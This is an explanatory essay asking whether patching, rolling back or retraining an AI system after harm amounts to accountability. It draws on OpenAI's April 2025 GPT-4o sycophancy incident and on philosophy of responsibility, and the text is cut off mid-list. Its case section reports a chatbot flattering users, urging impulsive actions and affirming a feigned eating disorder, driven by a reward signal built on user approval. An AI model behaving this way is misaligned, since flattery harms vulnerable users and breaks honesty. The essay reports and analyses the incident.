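# Can retraining and patching after an incident count as accountability for AI failures?

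## What a fix is and what accountability is

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people, its maker usually responds by changing the system. The maker may restore an older version, retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the product. Each of these is a fix, meaning a change made to a system after a failure that aims to stop the failure. Accountability is an older idea from politics and law that concerns people and institutions. It requires those with power to answer to others, who can question their explanation of how they used it and act on what they hear. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a fix can amount to accountability, partly because they use both words loosely. One failure, which the company responsible documented unusually well, helps to clarify them.

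### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT ran on a language model called GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing a new version of the model on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported, and the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retold, an exchange in which a user feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them ("I celebrate the clean burn of hunger"). This behaviour is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to responses that appeal to the quirks of the people rating them and so seem better than they are.

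The problem began in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers make each update by first training a general-purpose model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

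No test before release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The update did well on the company's standard test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But such trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so a taste for flattery could distort the training and then make the result look like a success. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

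By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for four or five days, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

OpenAI explained this to users in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, admitted "We fell short", briefly attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, and listed planned improvements. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin". In the second post, on 2 May, OpenAI gave the account of training and testing described above and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future releases. Willison compared this post to a good outage postmortem, the report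 engineers write after a service goes down. Neither post estimates how many people the update harmed or offers them anything beyond a better product.

### What each kind of fix changes

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. More ordinary software surrounds the weights, including the system prompt, filters, and features such as memory of past conversations. Fixes differ in which of these parts they change.

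| Fix | What it alters | OpenAI's response in April and May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one, weights included | Restored the previous GPT-4o |
| Changed instructions | The text of the system prompt; the weights stay as they were | Made late on 27 April |
| Filter | Separate software that screens requests or replies | Promised more "guardrails", without details |
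| Retraining | The weights themselves | Promised to refine its training methods |
| Removal of a feature | One function of the product | None reported |
| Withdrawal | The supply of the whole system or feature | None; ChatGPT stayed in service |

New instructions, filters and small amounts of extra training are also called patches. They are quick, which is why OpenAI changed the system prompt first. A rollback takes longer and discards whatever was good in the update along with the fault. It also restores a familiar version, which may have faults of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cited press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and noted that this began before the April update, though the update had made it much worse.

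Retraining goes deeper, but its results are hard to inspect. The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explained why. In a conventional program, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network, the kind of system that language models are, spreads what it has learned across all its connections, and engineers can only infer what is there by feeding it test inputs and watching what comes out. Confidence in a retrained model is therefore only as good as the tests, and in April 2025 the tests were what failed. (Whether such fixes last is a question for later.)

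A recall is a withdrawal or repair under a formal, usually legal, procedure in which the maker declares a defect and notifies owners and a regulator. No such procedure took place here. Every fix in the table also affects only future conversations, so someone who took the chatbot's advice on Saturday 26 April was no better off on Tuesday for the rollback.

### Accountability as a relation

The most widely borrowed definition of accountability comes from a debate about the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a meaning narrow enough to check whether a given official or agency was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain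 and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

OpenAI's response contained some of these parts. The actor was the company as a whole; neither post names the person who decided to release the update. In the second post, the company gave a fairly good account. It discussed its own conduct as well as the model's behaviour, and admitted that it had released the update even though testers had raised doubts. This was more than propaganda, which Bovens excludes from account-giving.

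The forum is harder to identify because OpenAI addressed the public at large. Bovens (2005) accepted that the general public can serve as a forum for public managers, but in his 2007 article he asks for an explanation directed at a specific forum, and he doubts that public reporting is full accountability where nobody can judge or sanction the actor. It is also doubtful that OpenAI was obliged to explain itself. Bovens accepts that an actor may impose this duty on itself, as long as it does not feel free to give any account it likes. OpenAI published its fuller second post after complaints about the first, which suggests some outside pressure, but it still chose what to disclose.

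Many people asked questions. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's discussion forum, one user asked when users would get a real understanding of how the model changed from day to day, and added, "There's no accountability." No one had a duty to reply to these questions, though a court can compel answers, as in the lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. Many users and bloggers also passed judgement, as did OpenAI itself.

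The remaining element is the possibility of consequences, which for Bovens separates being held to account from merely providing information, whether or not anyone imposes them. He counts informal consequences, including bad publicity, and OpenAI had some of that. Neither post mentions a regulator, a penalty or compensation.

So the April response explained the failure well but provided little of nearly everything that would have let someone else act on it. The rollback is not one of Bovens's parts of accountability. It could have been a consequence if a forum had demanded it; Bovens gives the example of forums that can block or amend an actor's decisions. But OpenAI noticed the problem, chose the remedy and decided when the matter was over. It was exercising control over its product, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation. OpenAI's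 first post promised to explore "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves, but asking users what they want in future is a form of participation that doesn't require anyone to justify what already happened.

Bovens wrote about public bodies and said little about who should sit in the forum when a private product hurts its users. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, combine his scheme with moral philosophy and argue that people harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always deserve a place in the forum, in person or through representatives, with the power to demand explanations. They also warn that calling a failure a "bug" makes it sound inevitable and nobody's fault. OpenAI admitted that it had made a bad decision, so the warning applies only in part. But it also wrote in the same post, "We can't predict every issue", which leaves room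 to treat the next failure as inevitable and nobody's fault.

### Responsibility, answerability and liability

People often use "accountability" interchangeably with several related terms, including "moral responsibility". Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame, which anyone can judge without an institution. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by contrast, describes accountability frameworks as organised systems with rules and sanctions. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person may be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did without being morally responsible for it. Others hold that a person cannot be accountable without first being responsible.

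Answerability is less demanding than accountability in Bovens's sense. A party is answerable if those affected may rightly demand a response from it, such as an explanation, an apology, a remedy or a reform. The demand can be legitimate even if no one has the power to enforce it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it, and the law sometimes imposes it on parties who did nothing wrong.

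The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders suggested in 2004 that a software agent can be accountable without being responsible, much as a dog can, because people can modify or delete the software just as they can correct the dog. On that view, fixes count as accountability almost by definition, and OpenAI's rollback was a sanction on GPT-4o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Deborah Johnson's reply that treating the machine as the culprit draws attention away from the people who built and released it, and leaves open who should make amends. Her reply seems right, since no one has identified a way that deletion harms a model, and deleting it gives the injured person no one to talk to.

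The distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility matters more for judging fixes than any of the previous ones. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) describes the first as responsibility for a state of affairs that an agent has already produced, and the second as a duty to bring one about in the future. Blame and compensation are backward-looking, while a promise to test for sycophancy is forward-looking, as is every fix in the table above.

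The two directions are connected, though. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of someone who undertakes to ensure that a decision-making algorithm does not discriminate against women. If an audit later finds that it favours men, blaming that person becomes appropriate because of the undertaking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more general claim that people's prior duties determine what they must answer for afterwards.

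OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before April, so there was a standard to hold the company to. The promises OpenAI made on 2 May raised that standard. If it released another model over its testers' objections, it could no longer use the excuse that, under its process, such objections had never been a reason to stop a release.

### The responsibility gap

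Much of the writing on AI and responsibility starts from a worry that backward-looking responsibility will fail altogether. Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This rule works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the results if a machine behaves as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a construction flaw. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that behaviour, since the lift had changed its own settings in use, and the operator did nothing wrong. Matthias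 called this a responsibility gap, where harm occurs and no one seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or find a way to live with the gap.

The April update does not fit this picture well. Users' clicks did shape the model, a little as office traffic shapes the lift. But OpenAI collected the clicks, decided how much they should count, tested the result and released it on a chosen day. Its own testers had warned it, and it could undo the release in about 24 hours. It did not foresee how several changes would interact, but that is a narrower excuse than having no control. Matthias himself noted that a lift manufacturer might still be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers properly. OpenAI conceded something similar when it wrote that it had not proactively announced the update and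 that its release notes had said too little.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias treated several problems as one. They call his gap the culpability gap, in which no one is fairly to blame. It existed before learning machines, because so many people contribute to an outcome in any large organisation that there may be no one to blame. They add a moral accountability gap, which arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system whose workings she cannot understand. The public accountability gap arises in government, where officials owe citizens an explanation but programmers and private contractors, whose work is hard to scrutinise, may have made the real choices. The active responsibility gap arises when the people who design and use AI are not aware,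 able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

OpenAI's own account of the update most naturally suggests a gap in active responsibility. The company had people studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work was part of its process for approving releases. There was also some moral accountability gap, because testers who could say only that the model felt wrong had little evidence to counter favourable metrics.

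Some philosophers think the worry about blame is overblown. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this argument, reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, so the comparison assumes what it needs to prove.

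Many others have shifted the question from blame to prevention. Even if no one had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame for a harm, someone may be able to prevent the next one, and a duty to do so does not depend on past fault. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, for instance, propose "shared responsibilization" as a solution to gaps in medical AI. This focus on taking responsibility makes fixes look far more respectable than a focus on blame does. It also appeals to companies, which generally prefer to discuss future versions rather than past failures. Matthias, by contrast, told The Irish Times (2023), nearly twenty years after his article, that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

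### Four positions on fixes

Four positions have grown out of these ideas, and they give different verdicts on a case like the April update.

- The forward-looking position holds that accountability exists to prevent further harm, so a maker that finds the cause of a failure and corrects the system has done what matters most.
- According to the structural position, a fix counts only when it also changes the people, incentives and institutions that produced the faulty system.
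- Restorative theorists hold that a maker owes accountability first to the people it has already harmed, who need acknowledgement and repair that no change to a model can give them.
- For defenders of the fault-based position, whoever acted wrongly should face blame, penalties or liability, and repairing the product afterwards does not cancel that debt.

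## The view that correcting the system is the accountability that matters

People usually respond to bad conduct with blame, and the forward-looking position begins by asking what blame is for. If the purpose is better behaviour, a company that finds out why its chatbot flattered users, and corrects it, has already achieved that purpose. Philosophers have defended each step of this argument, though seldom all of them together:

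1. Holding someone responsible is worth doing because it improves how they behave in future.
2. It therefore makes sense to hold anything responsible if criticism, correction or sanctions can improve its conduct, whether or not it has feelings or free will.
3. Engineers can correct an AI system, often more easily than anyone can reform a person.
4. Blaming people adds little to the correction and often gets in its way.
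5. So a maker that finds the cause of a failure and corrects the system has provided the accountability that matters most.

### Blame as a call to do better

Much of the work behind the first premise goes back to P.F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Philosophers had long argued about whether anyone can be responsible if earlier causes determine everything people do. Strawson thought they would learn more by looking at how people hold one another responsible, and especially at what he called the reactive attitudes, which include gratitude, resentment, indignation, guilt and forgiveness. He accepted that these attitudes help to regulate behaviour but denied that this effect alone explains them.

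Victoria McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, gives the effect a much larger role. In an example from Dane Leigh Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), a man promises to help a friend move house, then stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match, and the friend resents it. On McGeer's account, that resentment is a demand that the man explain himself or, if he has no good explanation, admit the wrong, regret it and commit to doing better. If he does, forgiveness is the natural reply, and it encourages him to keep the commitment. If he instead protests that he did nothing wrong, the two argue about what friends owe each other, and with luck at least one of them learns something.

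McGeer calls this scaffolding, because people need such exchanges to develop and maintain their sensitivity to moral reasons. Manuel Vargas (2015), in *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, defends a similar view, first set out in his book *Building Better Beings* (2013). He argues that the practice of praise and blame as a whole is justified because it makes participants better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Philosophers call this the agency cultivation model.

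This seems right about the friend, but it doesn't obviously favour fixes. McGeer thinks a person is a proper target of blame only if they can understand it as a moral complaint and become more sensitive to the reasons behind it. When users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, the model didn't respond in this way, but OpenAI did, judging by its second post. If holding someone responsible is valuable because it teaches them, the complaints in April 2025 taught the company, and the rollback was at most a sign that it had noticed the problem.

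### Holding a machine responsible

The argument needs its second premise to extend from people to machines, and Daniel Tigard (2021) supplies it in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*. Tigard argues that holding responsible comes before being responsible, so the thing to examine is what people can sensibly do when a machine causes harm. This reverses the usual order, in which someone is first responsible, because they acted freely and knew what they were doing, and others then discover this and respond.

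Tigard draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes between holding people responsible for their character, for their judgement, and for their regard for others. Someone who lacks one of these capacities may still be open to the responses that depend on another. Tigard thinks the same flexibility lets people correct or sanction an AI system to improve it, even though it feels no remorse. He does not claim that this is everything people mean by responsibility. In a follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, he writes that AI is too unlike human beings to bear the same sorts of responsibility, and he locates that responsibility mainly in the human community and its practices.

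Gogoshin went further in her 2021 article, arguing that a robot able to follow moral norms reliably would be a morally responsible agent. She pointed out that people cannot see one another's motives, so they praise and blame what they observe. The discomfort of being blamed affects behaviour directly, whatever a person's reasons for complying. A driver who fears disapproval and a driver who cares about pedestrians may drive in exactly the same way. Praise and blame therefore require of people, and produce in them, the same capacity to follow moral norms reliably that would make a robot responsible. She reserved the term "moral autonomy" for acting directly on moral reasons, and thought it neither realistic nor clearly desirable as a goal for robots. She left it to engineers to find out whether a robot that reliably follows moral norms can be built.

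Critics think this standard is too low. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that engineered products cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, and Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant object that machines lack the mutual vulnerability that human responsibility depends on. Gogoshin herself conceded that robots cannot feel guilty or be forgiven, and that blaming them might leave people looking for human scapegoats. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, see the wider debate as continuing an old dispute about how much the reactive attitudes matter, which would explain why more facts about machines have not settled it.

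Even someone who accepts Gogoshin's low bar for responsibility should hesitate to apply it to fixes. Gogoshin considers a machine responsible because it reliably behaves well, and a system that has just harmed people and needs correcting has not shown that it does. Gogoshin similarly argues that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity, although others treat them as responsible. A fix may bring a system up to that standard, but this is more like educating a child than holding an adult to account for past harm.

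### The ease of reforming a machine

Gogoshin had changed her approach by the time of *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), in which she assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in the traditional sense and argues that people would lose little as a result. She thinks the main purposes of holding people responsible are to encourage good behaviour, and so reduce harm, and to make wrongdoers meet the obligations that a wrong creates, such as apologising and repairing the damage. She thinks people can pursue both without blame. An apology often fails to satisfy its recipient, and a wrongdoer may promise to reform only to keep a job or a friend. AI systems, unlike humans, can in her words "be readily reformed".

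Ordinary engineering gives the third premise some support. OpenAI restored its earlier model for hundreds of millions of users in about a day, and no effort to reform people has worked that quickly at that scale. Some philosophers imagine machines that would do more of the correcting themselves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats human guilt as partly a way of correcting errors, because criticism prompts people to revise how they understand a situation in which they chose badly. It argues that a socially useful robot would need a mechanism that does the same job.

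But easy correction only helps if people correct the system in the right direction. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT were also a system of praise and blame, and the model seems to have responded to them too readily. It had no standard of its own for telling a good lesson from a bad one, so the result depended on the people who chose the signals and decided what counted as success. Tigard adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

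Gogoshin wants developers to keep training a system until its level of risk is morally acceptable, and she calls premature deployment a clear threat. She also wants the people affected to know how often and how badly a system fails, and to endorse its use beforehand. Her article therefore offers little support to a company that skips these steps and repairs its product as complaints arrive, even if it does so quickly.

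### Learning without blame

The fourth premise has the best practical evidence. Blame can make people worse at preventing harm, mainly by giving them a reason to hide their mistakes. Gogoshin takes an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early factories, managers punished workers for errors on the assembly line and dealt with problems by firing whoever stood nearest. Workers hid small faults or blamed each other, and the cars left the factory with several defects each. Toyota later began to treat finding a fault as useful work and to look for causes in the production process, and it then gained its reputation for quality. Waller also reports that errors in air traffic control fell sharply after a similar change.

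These examples illustrate the view well but are weak evidence for it. Waller rejects moral responsibility altogether, so he had reason to like them. Besides changing its attitude to blame, Toyota began to draw on its workers' expertise and to study production as a system. Gogoshin cites psychological research that also supports the view, including Hanna Pickard's finding that blame hinders change in people who misuse drugs. But that research concerns individuals who are personally blamed, and a technology company facing a fine is in a rather different position.

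Aviation offers a fuller test. In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following spring, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, responded with a programme that asked pilots and others to report hazards. The programme failed because people distrusted the FAA, as Eisenbraun (1980) describes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The FAA could punish the people it was asking for help, and many in aviation believed it had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions.

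The FAA then asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". The two agencies made an agreement in August 1975, and the new scheme began in April 1976. People sent their reports to NASA, whose analysts could telephone them for more detail before removing anything that identified them. Except in cases such as crimes and accidents, a prompt report also protected everyone involved in the incident from FAA discipline. Industry groups and the scheme's managers considered this protection critical to getting candid reports, as did the FAA at first. The reports led one airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in wet weather, others to improve their markings, and mapmakers to correct out-of-date charts.

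By 1979 the FAA believed that the immunity was stopping it from enforcing its rules, and its head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the immunity. Pilots' groups protested, and he settled for a compromise. An advisory committee's evaluation that year found that the scheme had increased the flow of safety information, though the FAA's own assessment of the benefits was largely negative. The evidence does not show how much of the increase was due to immunity. The scheme also offered confidentiality and sent reports to a body that people trusted, and the most vocal supporters of immunity were organisations whose members benefited from it.

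The scheme still runs, and its present terms say a good deal about what learning without blame involves. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a person broke the rules. It waives the fine or the suspension of a licence only if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
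- the agency has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA grants the waiver because it regards filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. But the waiver covers honest mistakes that people report, mostly before anyone has been hurt, while most arguments about AI fixes begin after harm has occurred. NASA asks people not to send it accident reports, and passes any it receives to the authorities with the names attached. Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent investigator.

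A related programme for airlines and other operators, the Aviation Safety Action Program, comes closer to replacing punishment with correction because, as the FAA describes it, the parties resolve safety issues through corrective action instead of discipline. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 262 operators and 767 programmes for pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and other groups. This is accountability by correction on a large scale, and it seems a respectable way to run a dangerous industry. But the regulator takes part in each programme, usually alongside a third party such as a union, so the operator doesn't decide alone what went wrong and whether the remedy is good enough, whereas OpenAI decided both itself in April 2025.

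Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, helped popularise the name for this approach in his book *Just Culture* (2007). A just culture lets people report mistakes without expecting punishment for honest error, but it does not tolerate all conduct. Dekker asks organisations to let those involved in a failure give their account of it and help prevent the next one. He thinks it matters less where an organisation draws the line between honest mistakes and unacceptable conduct than who has the authority to draw it.

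Software engineers adopted similar ideas. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment will withhold details that others need to understand a failure. Google's handbook on running large computer systems recommends "blameless" reviews, which look for the causes of an incident without accusing any person or team. OpenAI's second post on sycophancy took a similar approach and named nobody.

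All this makes a strong case for protecting the person who reports a problem, but a much weaker one for protecting the company. OpenAI's testers, who said that the model felt slightly off, should never have to fear punishment for saying so. Immunity encourages an airline mechanic to admit leaving a panel loose, which the airline could not easily find out otherwise. But when a company releases a faulty product to 500 million people, others have usually reported the failure already. Immunity might still encourage the company to be candid about what its managers knew beforehand, which outsiders can rarely see, but then it ought to depend on that candour, as it does for pilots.

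### Unsafe releases

Anders Søgaard and Filippos Stamatiou think that correcting a system does not address the decision to release it. In *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025), they imagine a spam filter that catches an email telling a parent that their only child has tested positive for HIV. The parent never sees it, and the child dies without treatment. Søgaard and Stamatiou say that debugging is an appropriate response to a filter that malfunctions, but that it does nothing to regulate the risk that developers will release unsafe products. A developer who expects only to have to debug later has little reason to delay a profitable release.

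Tigard allows "retrospective measures toward human associates (designers, programmers, or users)" as well as forward-looking measures aimed at the technology. His article on artificial responsibility cites a 1983 case in which a jury awarded $10 million over a killing by a robot, and the people behind the robot were expected to pay. A defender of fixes can therefore support both correcting a machine and pursuing the people behind it.

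Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that measures against developers would be well targeted. Training starts a neural network from random settings and adjusts it on random batches of data. The result is one of a vast number of possible networks, none of which anyone fully understands, and in use it receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that no one can separate the outputs a developer should have foreseen from those the developer could not, so developers must answer for everything their networks do or for nothing. They add that human actions are no easier to sort this way, so AI creates no special gap and the problem lies in the ordinary idea of responsibility.

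Their argument depends on a demanding definition of foreseeability, under which an event is foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. Careful people guard against much less likely events, and a driver who speeds past a school is negligent even though he will probably hit no one. OpenAI could not have predicted which user its model would praise for going hungry, but it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had no test for it. We can see that it failed to deal with a known type of risk without understanding every weight in the model. Measures against developers can therefore have a sensible target, which supports Tigard's position.

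It helps the original argument less, because once Tigard brings in the designers and programmers, the measures aimed at them provide the accountability that debugging could not. The same is true of Gogoshin's proposal that the people affected should approve a system before its release. Both are good answers to Søgaard and Stamatiou, but they add something to the fix.

### Why wrongdoers in particular

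In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace objects to the first premise. As Tigard reports the objection, accounts based on consequences do not fully explain the attitudes involved in blame, and they may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else. The friend left alone with the packing boxes resents the man in the sports bar for what he did, whatever effect the resentment has. And if only good effects mattered, it would be fine to blame an innocent person whenever that improved somebody's behaviour.

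Judging accountability only by the fix ignores how the failure came about. Suppose two companies release chatbots that tell some users to stop taking their medication. One company ignored its testers' warnings, while the other ran every sensible test and was unlucky. Both issue the same patch on the same day, with the same good results. If correcting the system is the accountability that matters, the two companies have done equally well, and ignoring the warnings doesn't count against the first.

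Vargas can reply that the practice of blame is justified by its effects as a whole, and that nobody has to calculate them each time they get angry. Blaming innocent people would be a poor way to teach anyone to notice moral reasons, so the rules of a good practice will single out wrongdoers. McGeer replies instead that wrongdoers deserve blame because they can learn from it, and that withholding it would treat them as less than persons. She thinks philosophers who ask whether a person truly merits blame have wrongly concentrated on the moment of action and on whether the person could, in some deep metaphysical sense, have acted otherwise. In her view, telling someone "you could have done otherwise" means that they have what it takes to do better.

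Both replies work fairly well for people, and perhaps for companies, which can change how they make decisions, but neither works for a patch. Leaving a language model uncorrected does not disrespect it. Tigard more or less accepts this. He says he was looking for general ways to hold very different things responsible, and that these will fall short of the fuller responsibility people ascribe to each other. He also mentions that courts and regulators fine corporations, although it is implausible that a corporation could respond to punishment as a person does.

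If, as Vargas replies, effects justify practices and not single acts, a defender of fixes has to show more than that a particular fix worked. The defender has to show that the general practice of accepting a fix and moving on makes companies more careful about what they release. Under that practice, the company that ignored its testers learns that the only consequence is about a day of engineering work.

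## The view that a fix counts only if it changes the people and institutions behind the system

Defenders of the structural position agree that accountability should make the future better, but they think a corrected model is the wrong improvement to aim for. A company that retrains a model but leaves its tests, targets and chain of command alone will probably build the next model in the same way. Defenders draw partly on a theory of how people become responsible and partly on work about sweatshops.

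### Responsible agents and well-behaved machines

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) deny that a lack of knowledge and control explains the responsibility gap. They point out that people often lack both. If that ruled out responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed stereotypes affect decisions, and people who explain their choices often make up the reasons afterwards, though psychologists dispute some of the experiments behind these claims.

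On this account, people can still be responsible because responsibility is a skill that others help them keep up. Vallor and Vierkant compare it to mountain biking, which takes constant practice, and contrast it with lactose intolerance, which a person simply has. This is the agency cultivation theory of McGeer and Vargas, but here it counts against accepting fixes as accountability. If the point of holding people responsible is to form responsible agents, then better behaviour alone doesn't show that the practice has worked. If engineers steered an asteroid away from Earth, nobody would conclude that the asteroid had become responsible, and much the same is true of a retrained model. Whatever moral quality its new behaviour has comes from the designers, users and regulators who understood what was wrong with the old behaviour. Vallor and Vierkant therefore reject Gogoshin's earlier view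 that reliably following moral norms is enough.

The learning therefore has to happen in people. Vallor and Vierkant count the people who build, run and regulate an AI system as part of it, and they think these people can answer for harm even when they cannot explain it. Someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver scrape it has done nothing wrong, but still owes the friend an account of what happened and help with the police report. In the same way, developers can be answerable for a harmful output they could not have predicted.

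Companies replace their models often, and the people who built a faulty model usually go on to build its successor. If they have learned nothing from the failure, the improvement may be lost when the model is replaced. So even a defender of fixes who cares only about reducing harm, and who thinks the moral growth of developers is their own affair, has a practical reason to want developers to learn.

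### The vulnerability gap

People who build AI systems often fail to learn from the harm they cause. Vallor and Vierkant think this is largely because the builders never have to face it. They ask readers to imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight. Her patient still knows who must answer for the mistake. The doctor's reputation, income and confidence are at stake, and seeing the patient's distress may lead the doctor to check her judgement with colleagues more often.

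Now suppose the patient uploads her laboratory results to an automated system, which makes the same mistake and leaves her permanently disabled. A medical professional, software engineers and data scientists check samples of the system's diagnoses from time to time. None of them has met the patient, and none clearly owes her an answer. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, meaning that no identifiable person both has a relationship of trust with the person harmed and is exposed to that person's response.

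They then change the example so that one medic invented, built and alone operates the system. She may understand its error no better than the team did, but she must undoubtedly answer for it. The gap therefore comes from dividing the work among many people, and AI divides it further than large organisations already did.

Customers need to be able to complain to someone who has some power to act. A decade ago, an airline's desk agent could phone the operations department and plead a stranded passenger's case. Today the agent may be able to do little more than point to an app. The passenger can still upset the agent, but the agent didn't cause the problem and can't solve it, so nobody learns anything from the anger.

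This argument conflicts somewhat with experience in aviation, where protecting people from punishment seems to have helped them report hazards. The conflict is limited because facing someone's anger is different from being fined or sacked. Vallor and Vierkant also think that harmed people owe those they confront some respect and a fair hearing. A manager who approves releases could meet injured users on those terms without fearing for her job.

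The argument for such meetings rests on imagined cases, with no evidence that developers who face the people they have harmed build safer systems afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant admit that they have a diagnosis and only part of a solution. They consider a proposal that organisations should cultivate a stable good character, as individuals do, but find it insufficient. Several organisations usually share in producing and running an AI system, and even an employee of a virtuous one may be able to offer an injured customer only sincere regret.

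### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory for harms that pass through many organisations. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is the clothing industry. Sweatshop workers, some only 13 or 14 years old, commonly work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season. Factory owners say they would lose orders if they paid more. Exporters press the owners to keep costs down, and the big brands press the exporters. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

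Young wanted the law to punish managers who cheat or beat their workers. But for each factory that closes, she wrote, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She called this structural injustice. The combined actions of many people and institutions, most of them following normal rules, put large groups at systematic risk of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty.

Young used the term "liability model" for the practice of finding the person or company whose voluntary and informed action caused a harm, then assigning blame, punishment or a duty to compensate. The model treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. Young thought it indispensable but incomplete, because it is of little use for judging people who contribute to injustice by doing what everyone expects of them. Convicting a factory manager can also make retailers and shoppers feel that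 the matter has nothing to do with them.

Young's alternative is the social connection model. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are at fault. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, because the process will go on causing harm until someone intervenes. It also requires people to question conditions that are treated as normal under the liability model, such as the pressure on suppliers to keep cutting their prices. No single shopper or supplier can change such a process, so they can meet the responsibility only by acting with others. Workers share it too. They have the strongest interest in reform and know things that outsiders don't, and Young cites research suggesting that inspection schemes run by employers often fail, or even do harm, when they leave workers out.

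Sharing a responsibility does not mean sharing it equally. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, sets out the four parameters that Young proposed for deciding who should do more:

- **Power** is the capacity to influence the process that produces the injustice.
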